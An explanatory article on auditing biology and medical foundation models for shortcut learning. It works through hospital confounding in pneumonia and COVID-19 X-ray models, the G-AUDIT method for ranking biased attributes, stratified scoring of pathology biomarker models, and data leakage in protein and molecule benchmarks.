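# Auditing biology and medical foundation models: testing whether they are right for the right reasons

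## What counts as the right reason, and why accuracy cannot show it

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Biologists and physicians now have such models for most kinds of data they collect. Auditing one means finding out which evidence its predictions depend on. Accuracy cannot show this, because a model can score very well by relying on something unrelated to the biology, such as which hospital took the image.

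The data vary widely, and so do the tasks. A typical task for each main kind of model:

- DNA sequences: judge whether a one-letter change in a gene is likely to cause disease.
- Proteins: predict whether a mutation will make a protein less stable.
- Small molecules: predict whether a candidate drug will bind to a given protein.
- Single cells, as readings of which genes are active in each: name the cell type.
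- Tissue images, usually scanned microscope slides: say whether a biopsy contains tumour.
- Physiological signals, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat: detect an irregular rhythm.
- Medical questions in words, sometimes with an image: pick the right diagnosis from four options.

Most of these models have two parts. The encoder, which holds nearly all of what the model learned in pretraining, turns an input into an embedding, a list of often hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the input. The task head is a small predictor that a user fits on top of the encoder, from labelled examples, for one task. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a network as a feature extractor followed by a classifier head. This can be written as *f*(*x*) = *h*(*a*(*x*)), where *x* is the input, *a*(*x*) the embedding and *h* the head. (Models that answer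 questions in words often have no separate head and write the answer directly.) The head can use only the information that the encoder has kept, and fitting favours whatever in the embedding predicts the labels, whether or not it is biology. An embedding may also contain a cue that the head never relies on, so whether the head uses a cue needs a separate test.

Developers usually judge a model on a benchmark, which consists of a fixed dataset with known answers, a task and a scoring method. They keep part of the data, commonly a random part, out of training and test the model on this held-out set. A common metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting a tie as half. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and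 guessing gives 0.5.

### What "right for the right reason" means

A model is right for the right reason on a task if its predictions depend on evidence that someone declared legitimate before the test, and if they hold when other cues change or stop correlating with the label. An auditor can check both conditions from the model's behaviour, and the model does not have to reason as a radiologist does. However, a check covers only the cues that someone thought to vary.

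The declaration has to come first because, once a result is in, people can find a defence for almost any cue. Alex DeGrave, a researcher at the University of Washington, gave an example in an Allen School (2021) news article, in which a system might judge from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and infer that COVID-19 is more likely. Age may well be a legitimate cue in a tool that estimates risk from everything known about a patient, but in a tool whose output a doctor then weighs together with the patient's age, it is counted twice. Pahde and colleagues make a related distinction between artefacts with no medical content, such as a scanner's watermark, and ones that mean something medically but do not cause the outcome, such as the marks a dermatologist draws on the skin near a lesion. Watermarks are easy to rule out, but whether a model may use skin marks depends on what the tool is for,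 which somebody has to decide.

Confounders, shortcuts, leakage and ordinary errors are easy to confuse. A confounder is a variable in the data, such as the hospital, that is associated with both the appearance of the input and the label. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but isn't the evidence the task is meant to use, and a model takes the shortcut when its predictions rest on that cue. A dataset can therefore be badly confounded even if a particular model makes little use of the confounder. Leakage means that information about the test answers reached the model during training, for instance because X-rays of one patient appear in both the training and test sets. Leakage can inflate the score even of a model that uses only the lungs, and the remedy is a new split. A model that misses a faint pneumonia in a blurred image may be using the right evidence and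 still make an ordinary error. Such errors lower the score, so they are less dangerous to the reader of a benchmark than shortcuts, which raise it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the rules a model might learn by which tests they pass. An overfitting rule works on the training data but fails on the held-out set. A shortcut passes both but fails once the data differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule passes all three tests. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing. At least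 three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no number of extra pictures with the same layout could have distinguished between them.

### Two hospitals, worked in full

The same thing happens with patients. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 people to a test set, and 800 people in A have the disease but only 200 in B. One model recognises only the hospital, and gives everyone in A a high score and everyone in B a low one. If a high score means "sick" and a low score means "healthy", the model is right for 800 people in A and 800 in B, an accuracy of 80%.

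For the AUROC, pair every sick person with every healthy one, which makes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 pairs:

- Sick in A, healthy in B: 800 × 800 = 640,000 pairs, ranked correctly.
- Both in A: 800 × 200 = 160,000 pairs, tied.
- Both in B: 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs, tied.
- Sick in B, healthy in A: 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs, ranked the wrong way round.

If each tied pair counts as half, the AUROC is (640,000 + 160,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.80. A random held-out split gives the same figure, apart from sampling noise, because it has the same mix of hospitals and disease rates as the training data.

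Suppose a second model examines the lungs and gives the correct yes or no for 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy ones in either hospital. On the random split, the two models have the same accuracy, the same AUROC and the same numbers of missed cases and false alarms. Their results differ only when someone tests them within a single hospital or changes the disease rates.

| Test set | Hospital-only model: accuracy | Hospital-only model: AUROC | Lung model: accuracy | Lung model: AUROC |
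|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out split | 80% | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Within either hospital | 80% | 0.50 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Disease rates swapped (A 20%, B 80%) | 20% | 0.20 | 80% | 0.80 |

Accuracy within a hospital still doesn't reveal the problem, because calling everyone in hospital A sick is right 80% of the time. AUROC within the hospital does, since a model that gives everyone there the same score cannot rank them. After the swap, the hospital-only model does worse than guessing because the link it relies on between hospital and disease is reversed.

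More patients from the same two hospitals would only narrow the error bars around 0.80. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists random splits among the causes of undetected shortcuts because they preserve the same biases in the training and test sets.

### Clever Hans, pneumonia and COVID-19

The horse in that title, Hans, performed in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out answers to sums with his hoof. In 1904 a commission concluded that no trickery was involved. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. He was watching for a slight relaxation in a person's posture as his taps reached the right number. His owner was unaware of giving any cue,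 and testing Hans on more sums under the original conditions would only have produced another excellent score.

The pneumonia study of Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, is close to the two-hospital example with real patients. They assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Labels for pneumonia were on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. An image network that they trained on Mount Sinai and NIH together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources. After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, the team added a trivial comparison that ignored the images and ranked each patient by the average pneumonia rate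 of the hospital. It scored 0.861. (The pair-counting above, applied to the full image counts, gives 0.857.)

The jointly trained network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Networks trained on only one hospital's data scored 0.802 and 0.750 on their own hospital's patients, so pooling the data did almost nothing to help tell sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital. On the Indiana images, the joint network scored 0.815, which is no worse than its scores within its own hospitals, although people often quote this study as showing a fall from 0.931 to 0.815 on outside data. Much of the 0.931 came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

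This is consistent with a shortcut but does not prove one. Zech and colleagues found stronger evidence in an experiment where they set the disease rates themselves. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
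|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 5%, NIH 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the sites where it was trained. As the rates moved apart, its score at the training sites rose and its score in Indiana fell. Choosing between these networks by the usual benchmark would therefore have meant picking the one that did worst in Indiana.

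The same problem can arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error on the test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand. Part of the gap between hospitals may also come from labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

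COVID-19 X-ray datasets were a more extreme case. Few X-rays of infected patients were available early in the pandemic, so several groups took all their positive training images from one source and all their negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the sources, however trivial, perfectly separates positive from negative images. They rebuilt such a dataset from 112,120 negative NIH images and 408 images, most of them positive, taken from scientific figures and websites. For comparison, they built a second dataset from one region of Spain, where both classes came from similar hospitals.

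DeGrave and colleagues found that a network trained on the first dataset scored 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset but 0.76 on the Spanish images. A network trained on the Spanish data scored 0.995 on held-out Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. They write that half the performance is lost, presumably meaning the margin above chance (0.5), which fell from 0.492 to 0.26 for the first network. The second network's failure is more instructive because the Spanish dataset had looked like the more carefully designed of the two.

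The researchers then checked other explanations. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. It also remained with simpler models, including one in which a frozen encoder, pretrained on everyday photographs, fed 1,024 numbers to a simple task head. That model is particularly relevant here because foundation models are often used this way. Its encoder was frozen, so the confounded labels caused the gap through the head alone.

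To test whether the network used a specific cue, the team took a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray and swapped the small left/right markers that technicians place on the images. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. The positive image's probability fell only from above 99.9% to just under 99%, so the marker was far from the network's only evidence. Swapping the markers changed the output significantly more than swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size, which the team used as a control. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason reviewers found a lack of clinically viable X-ray models a year into the pandemic.

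Testing a model at a new hospital helps a great deal, but some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at outside hospitals, so even part of the 0.76 may not come from signs of lung disease. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that detects the tube could score well at many hospitals and still miss untreated patients in the emergency room.

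Stable accuracy on outside data also does not show that a model is right for the right reasons. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.82 on later images from the model's own source and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. These results rule out heavy dependence on the quirks of one source, and a steady 0.82 is more useful than a 0.99 that collapses on new data, but they do not show what the model is responding to. A drop in performance does not always come from a shortcut, either. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared models across four large public collections and found that they scored well on their own collection and markedly worse on others. The losses were larger in measures of how well a model retrieves positive cases than in AUROC, but such measures also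 fall when the disease is rarer in the new data.

*The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) calls benchmarks necessary but insufficient evidence, because they show whether a model performs well but not why. An audit investigates why, using different data and a different comparison.

| | Benchmark check | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How often is the model right on data like its training data? | Which evidence do its predictions depend on? |
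| Data used | A held-out set, usually a random part of the same collection | Subgroups, data from new places, and inputs or disease rates that the auditor has altered |
| Comparison made | This model against other models | The same model before and after a cue changes, and against a predictor that has only the cue |
| Possible verdicts | Better than, equal to or worse than the previous best | Relies on a named cue; no reliance found on the cues tested; undecidable with the data at hand |

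## Listing the suspect cues and scoring the model within subgroups

Before anyone sees a result, the auditor writes down what the model is supposed to detect and lists the cues it could use, marking each as permitted, forbidden or doubtful. The people who collected the data have to help, because a pathologist or scanner technician will think of cues that a programmer would miss.

For a microscope slide, the cues a model should not rely on are mostly technical. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists staining protocols, scanner optics, magnification, image compression, fixation (the chemical preservation of the tissue) and section thickness among the differences between collections that make a model's results hard to transfer.

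Tumour grade is much harder to place. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal a cancer looks under the microscope. It is real biology, and it matters to the patient. But suppose a developer claims that a model detects a mutation in one particular gene, and that this mutation is more common in high-grade tumours. A model that recognises only high grade will score well, and it will call high-grade tumours mutated whether they are or not. For that claim, grade is a shortcut. For a model that claims to predict survival, grade is evidence it ought to use. The list therefore has to name the claim alongside the cue, as in this illustration for colorectal cancer slides:

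| Cue | Claim: "detects a mutation in the BRAF gene" | Claim: "ranks patients by risk of death" |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour grade | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Another mutation that often occurs with BRAF | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Signs of the patient's age | Doubtful | Permitted, unless the doctor adds age separately |
| Hospital | Forbidden | Doubtful: care differs between hospitals, but the link may not hold elsewhere |
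| Stain, scanner, compression | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The risk from a suspect cue depends partly on which patients are in the dataset. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) examined age in chest X-ray models that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In the NIH dataset, patients with effusion averaged 51.3 years old and patients without it 48.2. The researchers then preferentially removed older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, until the gap reached 11.2 years. Models trained on the altered data represented age more strongly, although only the selection of patients had changed.

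The list should also define the label. The colorectal review notes that studies determine BRAF status by antibody staining, a DNA amplification test or sequencing, and that these methods sometimes disagree. If two hospitals use different methods, the label partly depends on the hospital.

Writing the subgroups down in advance guards against chance findings. With 20 independent subgroups and no real differences, the probability that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* requires predefined subgroup analyses for any claim that a model is fair. The same approach also works outside medicine. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* (2021) examined models that predict which proteins bind to each other. These models did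 well mainly on proteins from the network they were trained on. In the paper's framework, the auditor writes down each suspected bias as a hypothesis, then changes the training data or the model to confirm or reject it.

### Ranking the suspects with G-AUDIT

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method for ranking suspect cues before anyone trains a model for the task. The method, from a team at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, works on attributes, meaning any recorded property of a sample, such as the patient's age or the camera. An attribute is a risk if it both predicts the label (its utility) and can be recovered from the input by a model (its detectability). Detectability matters because the model normally receives only the image, not the recorded attributes.

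Utility is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

H(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit when sick and healthy are equally common and 0 when everyone has the same label. H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the earlier example of two hospitals with disease rates of 80% and 20%, H(*Y* | *A*) is 0.72 bits, so the hospital has a utility of 0.28. Drenkow and colleagues also correct for agreement expected by chance and use a scale on which 1 means that the attribute determines the label.

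To measure detectability, the auditor divides the dataset into several parts. For each part, the auditor trains a separate network on the other parts to predict the attribute from the input *X*, then uses it to predict the attribute for the samples in that part. This gives every sample a predicted attribute *Â*, and the detectability is MI(*A*; *Â*).

If one hospital has most of the sick patients, a network could guess the hospital by recognising the disease. Where the disease affects the input, as it does in most medical images, the auditor therefore trains one network on the sick patients and another on the healthy ones, so that neither can identify the hospital from the disease.

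The same precaution backfires when the input influences the label instead. Drenkow and colleagues give the example of trauma wounds and disease as separate causes of death. To put numbers on their example, suppose that of 1,000 patients, 100 have wounds and 100 have the disease, including 10 who have both, and that everyone with either one dies. Among all patients, the disease affects 10% of those with wounds and 10% of those without, so the two are unrelated. Among the 190 who died, 10 of the 100 with wounds had the disease, as did all 90 without wounds. Death is a collider here, meaning a variable with two causes, and splitting the data by a collider creates an association that did not exist before.

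The team applied the method to telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images. They left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
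| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions rank highest. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same resolution, so the networks must have recovered the dimensions from something else in the picture. Height and width are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic.

In a balanced dataset with two equally large clinics, a utility of 0.05 corresponds to disease rates of about 63% and 37%. To estimate how much performance a model could lose at a given utility, Drenkow and colleagues add an artificial mark to the images that any network can detect. They start with a mark that matches the label perfectly, flip it for randomly chosen samples until it has the desired utility, and train a model for the task. They then test the model on images in which the mark always indicates the wrong label. At the utilities of the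 top three skin attributes, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect than the mark and their link to the label will rarely reverse completely.

In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, team member Mathias Unberath explains how a clinic can become a cue. One clinic specialises in cancer and another sees general skin complaints. Their cameras differ in quality, and the cancer clinic often lays a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth. A model trained on images from both can learn to treat a ruler and a certain image quality as signs of cancer, but neither cue helps someone using a smartphone at home. Rulers are not among the seven attributes in the table. Image size and year may capture some of their effect, but G-AUDIT cannot score rulers themselves until someone records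 which images contain them.

Skin colour has a utility of zero here because it does not predict malignancy in this collection. Models may still work less well on some skin colours than on others. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites a meta-analysis with a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin, but notes doubts about the scale used to classify skin colour. One likely reason for the gap is that many skin cancer datasets consist mostly of images of lighter skin, as *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* observes.

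G-AUDIT also works on text and tables. In 5,201 extracts from medical records, which experts had labelled for stigmatising language about patients, clinical specialty had a higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. Race and sex remain suspect because they overlap with specialty. All the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In 34,386 intensive care records, some of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Treatments such as ventilation and noradrenaline were also highly detectable. These treatments are suspect cues for a model that predicts death, because doctors give them to patients they already believe to be very ill.

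The ranking yields hypotheses about what a model might use, and some evidence suggests they are good ones. An earlier version of the method, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably picked out nearly imperceptible planted artefacts in tests with hundreds of trained models. In the intensive care data, detectability also correlated strongly (0.75 to 0.92, depending on the type of model) with how well the attributes could be read out of a trained model. But the method scores attributes one at a time, so two attributes that predict the label only in combination would both score zero. Valid medical evidence can also score high, so Drenkow and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to judge which cues are legitimate.

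### Scoring within strata

The simplest way to test whether a model relies on a listed cue is to hold the cue constant. The auditor divides the test patients into strata, groups that share a value of the cue, and calculates the AUROC within each stratum. If the model relies only on the cue, its AUROC drops to 0.5, as the hospital-only model's did. To check whether a smaller drop could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle patients between the strata many times and count how often random groups of the same size have an AUROC as low.

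Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues at the University of Warwick did this on a large scale for models that predict molecular biomarkers from ordinary stained slides. These biomarkers are measurable features of the tumour, such as mutations, that often guide treatment. The team's March 2026 study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). The team first looked for biomarkers that occur together more or less often than expected by chance. They then scored each model within subgroups defined by the linked biomarkers, by tumour grade, and by the total number of mutations in the tumour.

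BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability (MSI) show why this matters. MSI is a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA, which happens when a tumour cannot repair its DNA properly. In colorectal cancer, MSI and BRAF mutations often occur together. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and that 60 of those 150 carry a BRAF mutation, against 51 of the other 850. A model that detects MSI perfectly but uses no other information about BRAF then has an AUROC of 0.72 as a BRAF test. Its AUROC is only 0.50 among tumours with MSI, and the same among those without it. It misses 51 of the 111 mutated tumours and flags 90 that have no mutation. Confusing the two would matter for treatment, because MSI points towards immunotherapy, while the common BRAF mutation calls for drugs that block BRAF and related proteins. Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* reports,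 in the replies to reviewers, that performance dropped substantially both for MSI models within groups of the same BRAF status and for BRAF models within groups of the same MSI status.

Reviewers asked whether the problem was limited to older methods, so the team added TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. They fitted two kinds of task head to its embeddings, one predicting a single biomarker and the other predicting several jointly. The results below are for mutations in TP53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours, in endometrial cancer. The team trained the models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), and CPTAC is an outside collection.

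| Collection | Task head | AUROC, all grades | AUROC, high grade only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | Single biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| TCGA | Joint | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| CPTAC | Single biomarker | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CPTAC | Joint | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Within TCGA, most of the margin above chance remains, so these heads were using more than grade. The fall in CPTAC, the outside collection, is more worrying. TP53 mutations are more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in high-grade tumours in CPTAC, and the researchers attribute the fall to this reversal. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that responded only to grade would have scored 0.5 on high-grade tumours in both collections, and one of their older models scored 0.70 in TCGA and 0.36 in CPTAC. Something else linked to the mutation may also have reversed, or the stratum may have been small.

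Another reviewer suspected that differences between populations, not biology, caused the drops. The team repeated the grade analysis for breast cancer in White patients only. A model for the oestrogen receptor, which determines whether hormone therapy is likely to work, still scored 0.85 overall but 0.66 in the lowest grade. Race is therefore an unlikely explanation, but differences between the hospitals that supplied the slides could still be responsible. The team also trained new TP53 models for breast cancer within each grade. These scored about 0.73, compared with 0.84 for the pooled model, though part of this drop may come from having fewer patients to train on.

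University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that such models were just over 80% accurate on certain tasks, compared with about 75% for the pathologist's grade alone. Grade plays the same part here as the hospital averages did in the pneumonia study. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author, argues that a model with no information beyond grade has merely automated a shortcut. Five points is a small gain for a large model, but the comparison alone doesn't show that the model relies on grade, since two predictors can reach similar scores from different evidence. A better test is to fit one predictor on grade and another on grade plus the model's output, and compare the two on new patients.

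In the Nature Biomedical Engineering file, the Warwick team rejects these models as replacements for molecular tests but considers them reasonable for triage with mandatory confirmation, for old samples with too little tissue left to test, and for screening in drug development. This seems right, but confirmatory testing catches only the false alarms. If only high-scoring patients go on to the molecular test, nobody will discover the mutated tumours that the model scored low, which in the BRAF example are the 51 without MSI. A triage tool's rate of missed cases therefore also needs to be reported for each stratum.

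### Comparing groups of patients

Scoring within strata can also show whether a model performs worse for some patients than for others. Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* describes a December 2025 Harvard Medical School study in which Kun-Hsing Yu and colleagues tested four pathology models on slides of 20 cancer types. In about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, performance differed between groups defined by self-reported race, gender or age. For instance, the models were worse at telling subtypes of lung cancer apart when the patient was male or African American, and worse at telling subtypes of breast cancer apart when the patient was young.

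The researchers offer three explanations for the gaps, only some of which involve a shortcut. Some groups contributed fewer slides, so the models had less to learn from. But gaps sometimes remained when groups had similar numbers of slides, which the researchers attribute partly to some cancers being more common in certain groups, and partly to the models using mutations as a proxy for cancer type, which works less well in groups where those mutations are rarer. A gap between groups is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show which cue the model used.

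Their remedy, FAIR-Path, adds a contrastive learning step that trains the model to emphasise differences between cancer types in its representation of a slide and to play down differences between demographic groups. This reduced the disparities by around 88%. A gap can also shrink because the better-served group loses accuracy, so the score for each group matters as much as the difference. The reduction may not hold at new hospitals. Lab Manager's *AI Medical Image Analyses Can Be Biased* reports on a separate study of debiased medical image models, in which two other kinds of remedy worked only for patients like those in the training data.

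### Where stratified scores mislead

Splitting patients by grade, hospital and a second mutation at the same time can easily produce strata of about 50 patients. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 measured on 10 patients with a mutation and 40 without has a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.94, which is too wide to distinguish a serious shortcut from none. With 100 and 400 patients, the interval is about 0.69 to 0.81. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* removed features that overlapped with race from a model that reads pathology reports. The model's scores changed by at most 1.1 percentage points in the three largest racial groups but varied more in the smaller ones, where the effect could not be measured precisely. The Warwick team recommends calculating in advance how many patients each stratum needs.

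Merging small groups makes the scores steadier but can hide the differences the auditor is looking for. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* pooled racial categories with fewer than 20 patients as "Others" and had no recorded race for 165 of its 941 TCGA patients. An auditor cannot stratify by a cue that nobody recorded, like the rulers.

Strata are hardest to handle when the disease helps create them. A TP53 mutation may contribute to a tumour becoming high-grade. If so, comparing only high-grade tumours removes some of the mutation's visible effects, and even a model that had correctly learned those effects would score lower. Grade can also act as a collider, as death did in the trauma example. A high-grade tumour without the mutation must have become high-grade through some other cause. If that cause is visible on the slide, it can raise or lower the score for reasons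 unrelated to TP53.

Which score to trust depends on the claim being tested. A pathologist who already has the grade wants to know what the model adds, and the score within each grade measures that, however the mutation and the grade are causally related. If the developer claims that the model recognises the effects of the mutation itself, a lower score within grades than overall is ambiguous, and the auditor has to alter the inputs to test the claim.

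## Checking whether the test answers were already in the training data

Scoring within subgroups does not help if the model was trained on the test cases, because its score then stays high in every subgroup. A random held-out set prevents this only when the items are independent, which is rare in biological data.

Medical datasets often contain several images of the same patient. If every patient contributes four X-rays and a developer assigns a random 80% of the images to training, the chance that at least one of the patient's other three images is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, for any test image. A model that recognises the patient, perhaps by an old rib fracture, can then repeat the diagnosis from the training images. Proteins share ancestry, so a test protein usually has relatives in the training set with much the same structure and function. Chemists make molecules in series,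 often dozens of small variations on one core, and the members of a series tend to behave alike.

Even when a developer splits the labelled examples perfectly, test data can still leak in through an encoder whose pretraining data included it. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Context Help?*, checked for this overlap in DUD-E, a benchmark of molecules that bind to a given protein and decoys that presumably do not. Half of the binding molecules were also in ChEMBL, the public database Cheng and Zhang had used to pretrain their own model. For two of the ten proteins, the share was 97% or more. ChEMBL records measured activities, so such an overlap can include the answers as well as the inputs.

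### Choosing a split

The remedy is to decide which items belong together and keep each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Some leakage remains however the items are grouped.

| Data | Keep together | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, X-rays, heart traces | Everything from one patient | Sites, scanners and stains that patients share; one person registered twice |
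| Single cells | All cells from one donor | Donors whose samples a laboratory processed in one batch |
| Proteins | Sequences above a similarity threshold, such as 40% identical | Distant relatives with the same fold and binding pocket |
| Genetic variants | All variants in a gene and its close relatives | Traits of whole genes, such as how little they vary between species |
| Small molecules | Molecules with the same scaffold, the core of connected rings | Similar molecules whose scaffolds differ slightly |
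| Molecules tested on proteins | All data on one target protein | The same molecules tested on a related target |
| Medical questions, new structures | Everything after a cut-off date | Rewordings and repeats of older items |

Scaffold splits are less reliable than their reputation suggests. The blog post *Deep Learning for Protein-Ligand Binding* cites a 2024 analysis by Guo and colleagues, who found that these splits still overestimate performance because molecules with different scaffolds are often similar overall. A scaffold split also doesn't prevent a model from using the habits of the laboratory that designed the molecules as a cue, which the next section discusses.

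Date splits resemble real use, where a model is applied to data newer than its training data, but researchers keep returning to old subjects, so new data can closely resemble old data. *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, a commentary on drug discovery software, shows eight supposedly new structures from a popular test set that are nearly identical to structures deposited before 2021. Cheng and Zhang trained on data up to 2020 and scored a steady AUROC of 0.843 on molecules from 2021 to 2024. They take this as evidence that the model generalises to future chemistry. It may be, but chemists also keep working on old series of molecules, and a date split alone cannot show whether the score reflects generalisation or similarity to the training data.

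### A lookup with no learned parameters

If the training set contains near copies of the test items, a program that only searches for near copies should score well on the test. Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025) built such a program in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*. LIT-PCBA is a benchmark for virtual screening, in which software ranks a large library of molecules so that chemists can test the most promising ones. It covers 15 protein targets, each with measured active and inactive molecules, and its designers had split the molecules by a procedure meant to prevent such overlap.

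The lookup scores a molecule in four steps:

1. Convert the molecule to a fingerprint, a list of 4,096 zeros and ones in which each one marks the presence of some small chemical fragment.
2. Compare it with a training active by the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of ones the two fingerprints share divided by the number of positions where either has a one. If the fingerprints have 50 and 45 ones and share 35, the similarity is 35 / (50 + 45 − 35) = 0.58.
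3. Repeat this for every training active and keep the highest value as the molecule's score.
4. Rank all the test molecules by score.

The metric is the enrichment factor, which is the number of actives in the top 1% of the ranking divided by the number expected by chance. For the target GBA, the test set has 41 actives among 72,240 molecules, so a random top 1% would contain 0.41 actives on average. The lookup found six, for a score of 14.6. Huang and colleagues compared it with EspSim and ShapeSim, two published encoders that represent the three-dimensional charge and shape of a molecule, which found seven and five actives respectively on GBA.

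| Method | Median enrichment, 15 targets | Mean enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 4.15 | 4.35 |
| EspSim | 4.15 | 4.66 |
| ShapeSim | 4.15 | 5.21 |
| Lookup, averaged with similarity to ligands from crystal structures | 4.33 | 5.83 |

The three-way tie in the median is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well, because it rests on a single target. The middle target for all three is MTORC1, where each found one active out of 24. Most of ShapeSim's lead over the lookup in the mean also comes from one extra molecule on another target. The results show that the benchmark cannot distinguish the lookup from the encoders, not that the lookup is as good. This is a serious flaw in a benchmark that developers use to claim progress.

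Huang and colleagues also found 2,491 inactive molecules that appear in both the training and test sets when stereochemistry (the spatial arrangement of otherwise identical molecules) is ignored. These cannot explain the lookup's score, because it never uses the inactives. Pairs of similar actives with one molecule in each set are more relevant. The target ALDH1 has 323 such pairs (Tanimoto 0.6 or higher), but GBA, where the lookup did best, has only 12. Some of the lookup's success is therefore probably ordinary chemistry, because molecules that resemble a known binder often do bind. This resemblance is legitimate evidence for a model that is supposed to extend a known series, but a shortcut for one that is supposed to find new kinds of drug.

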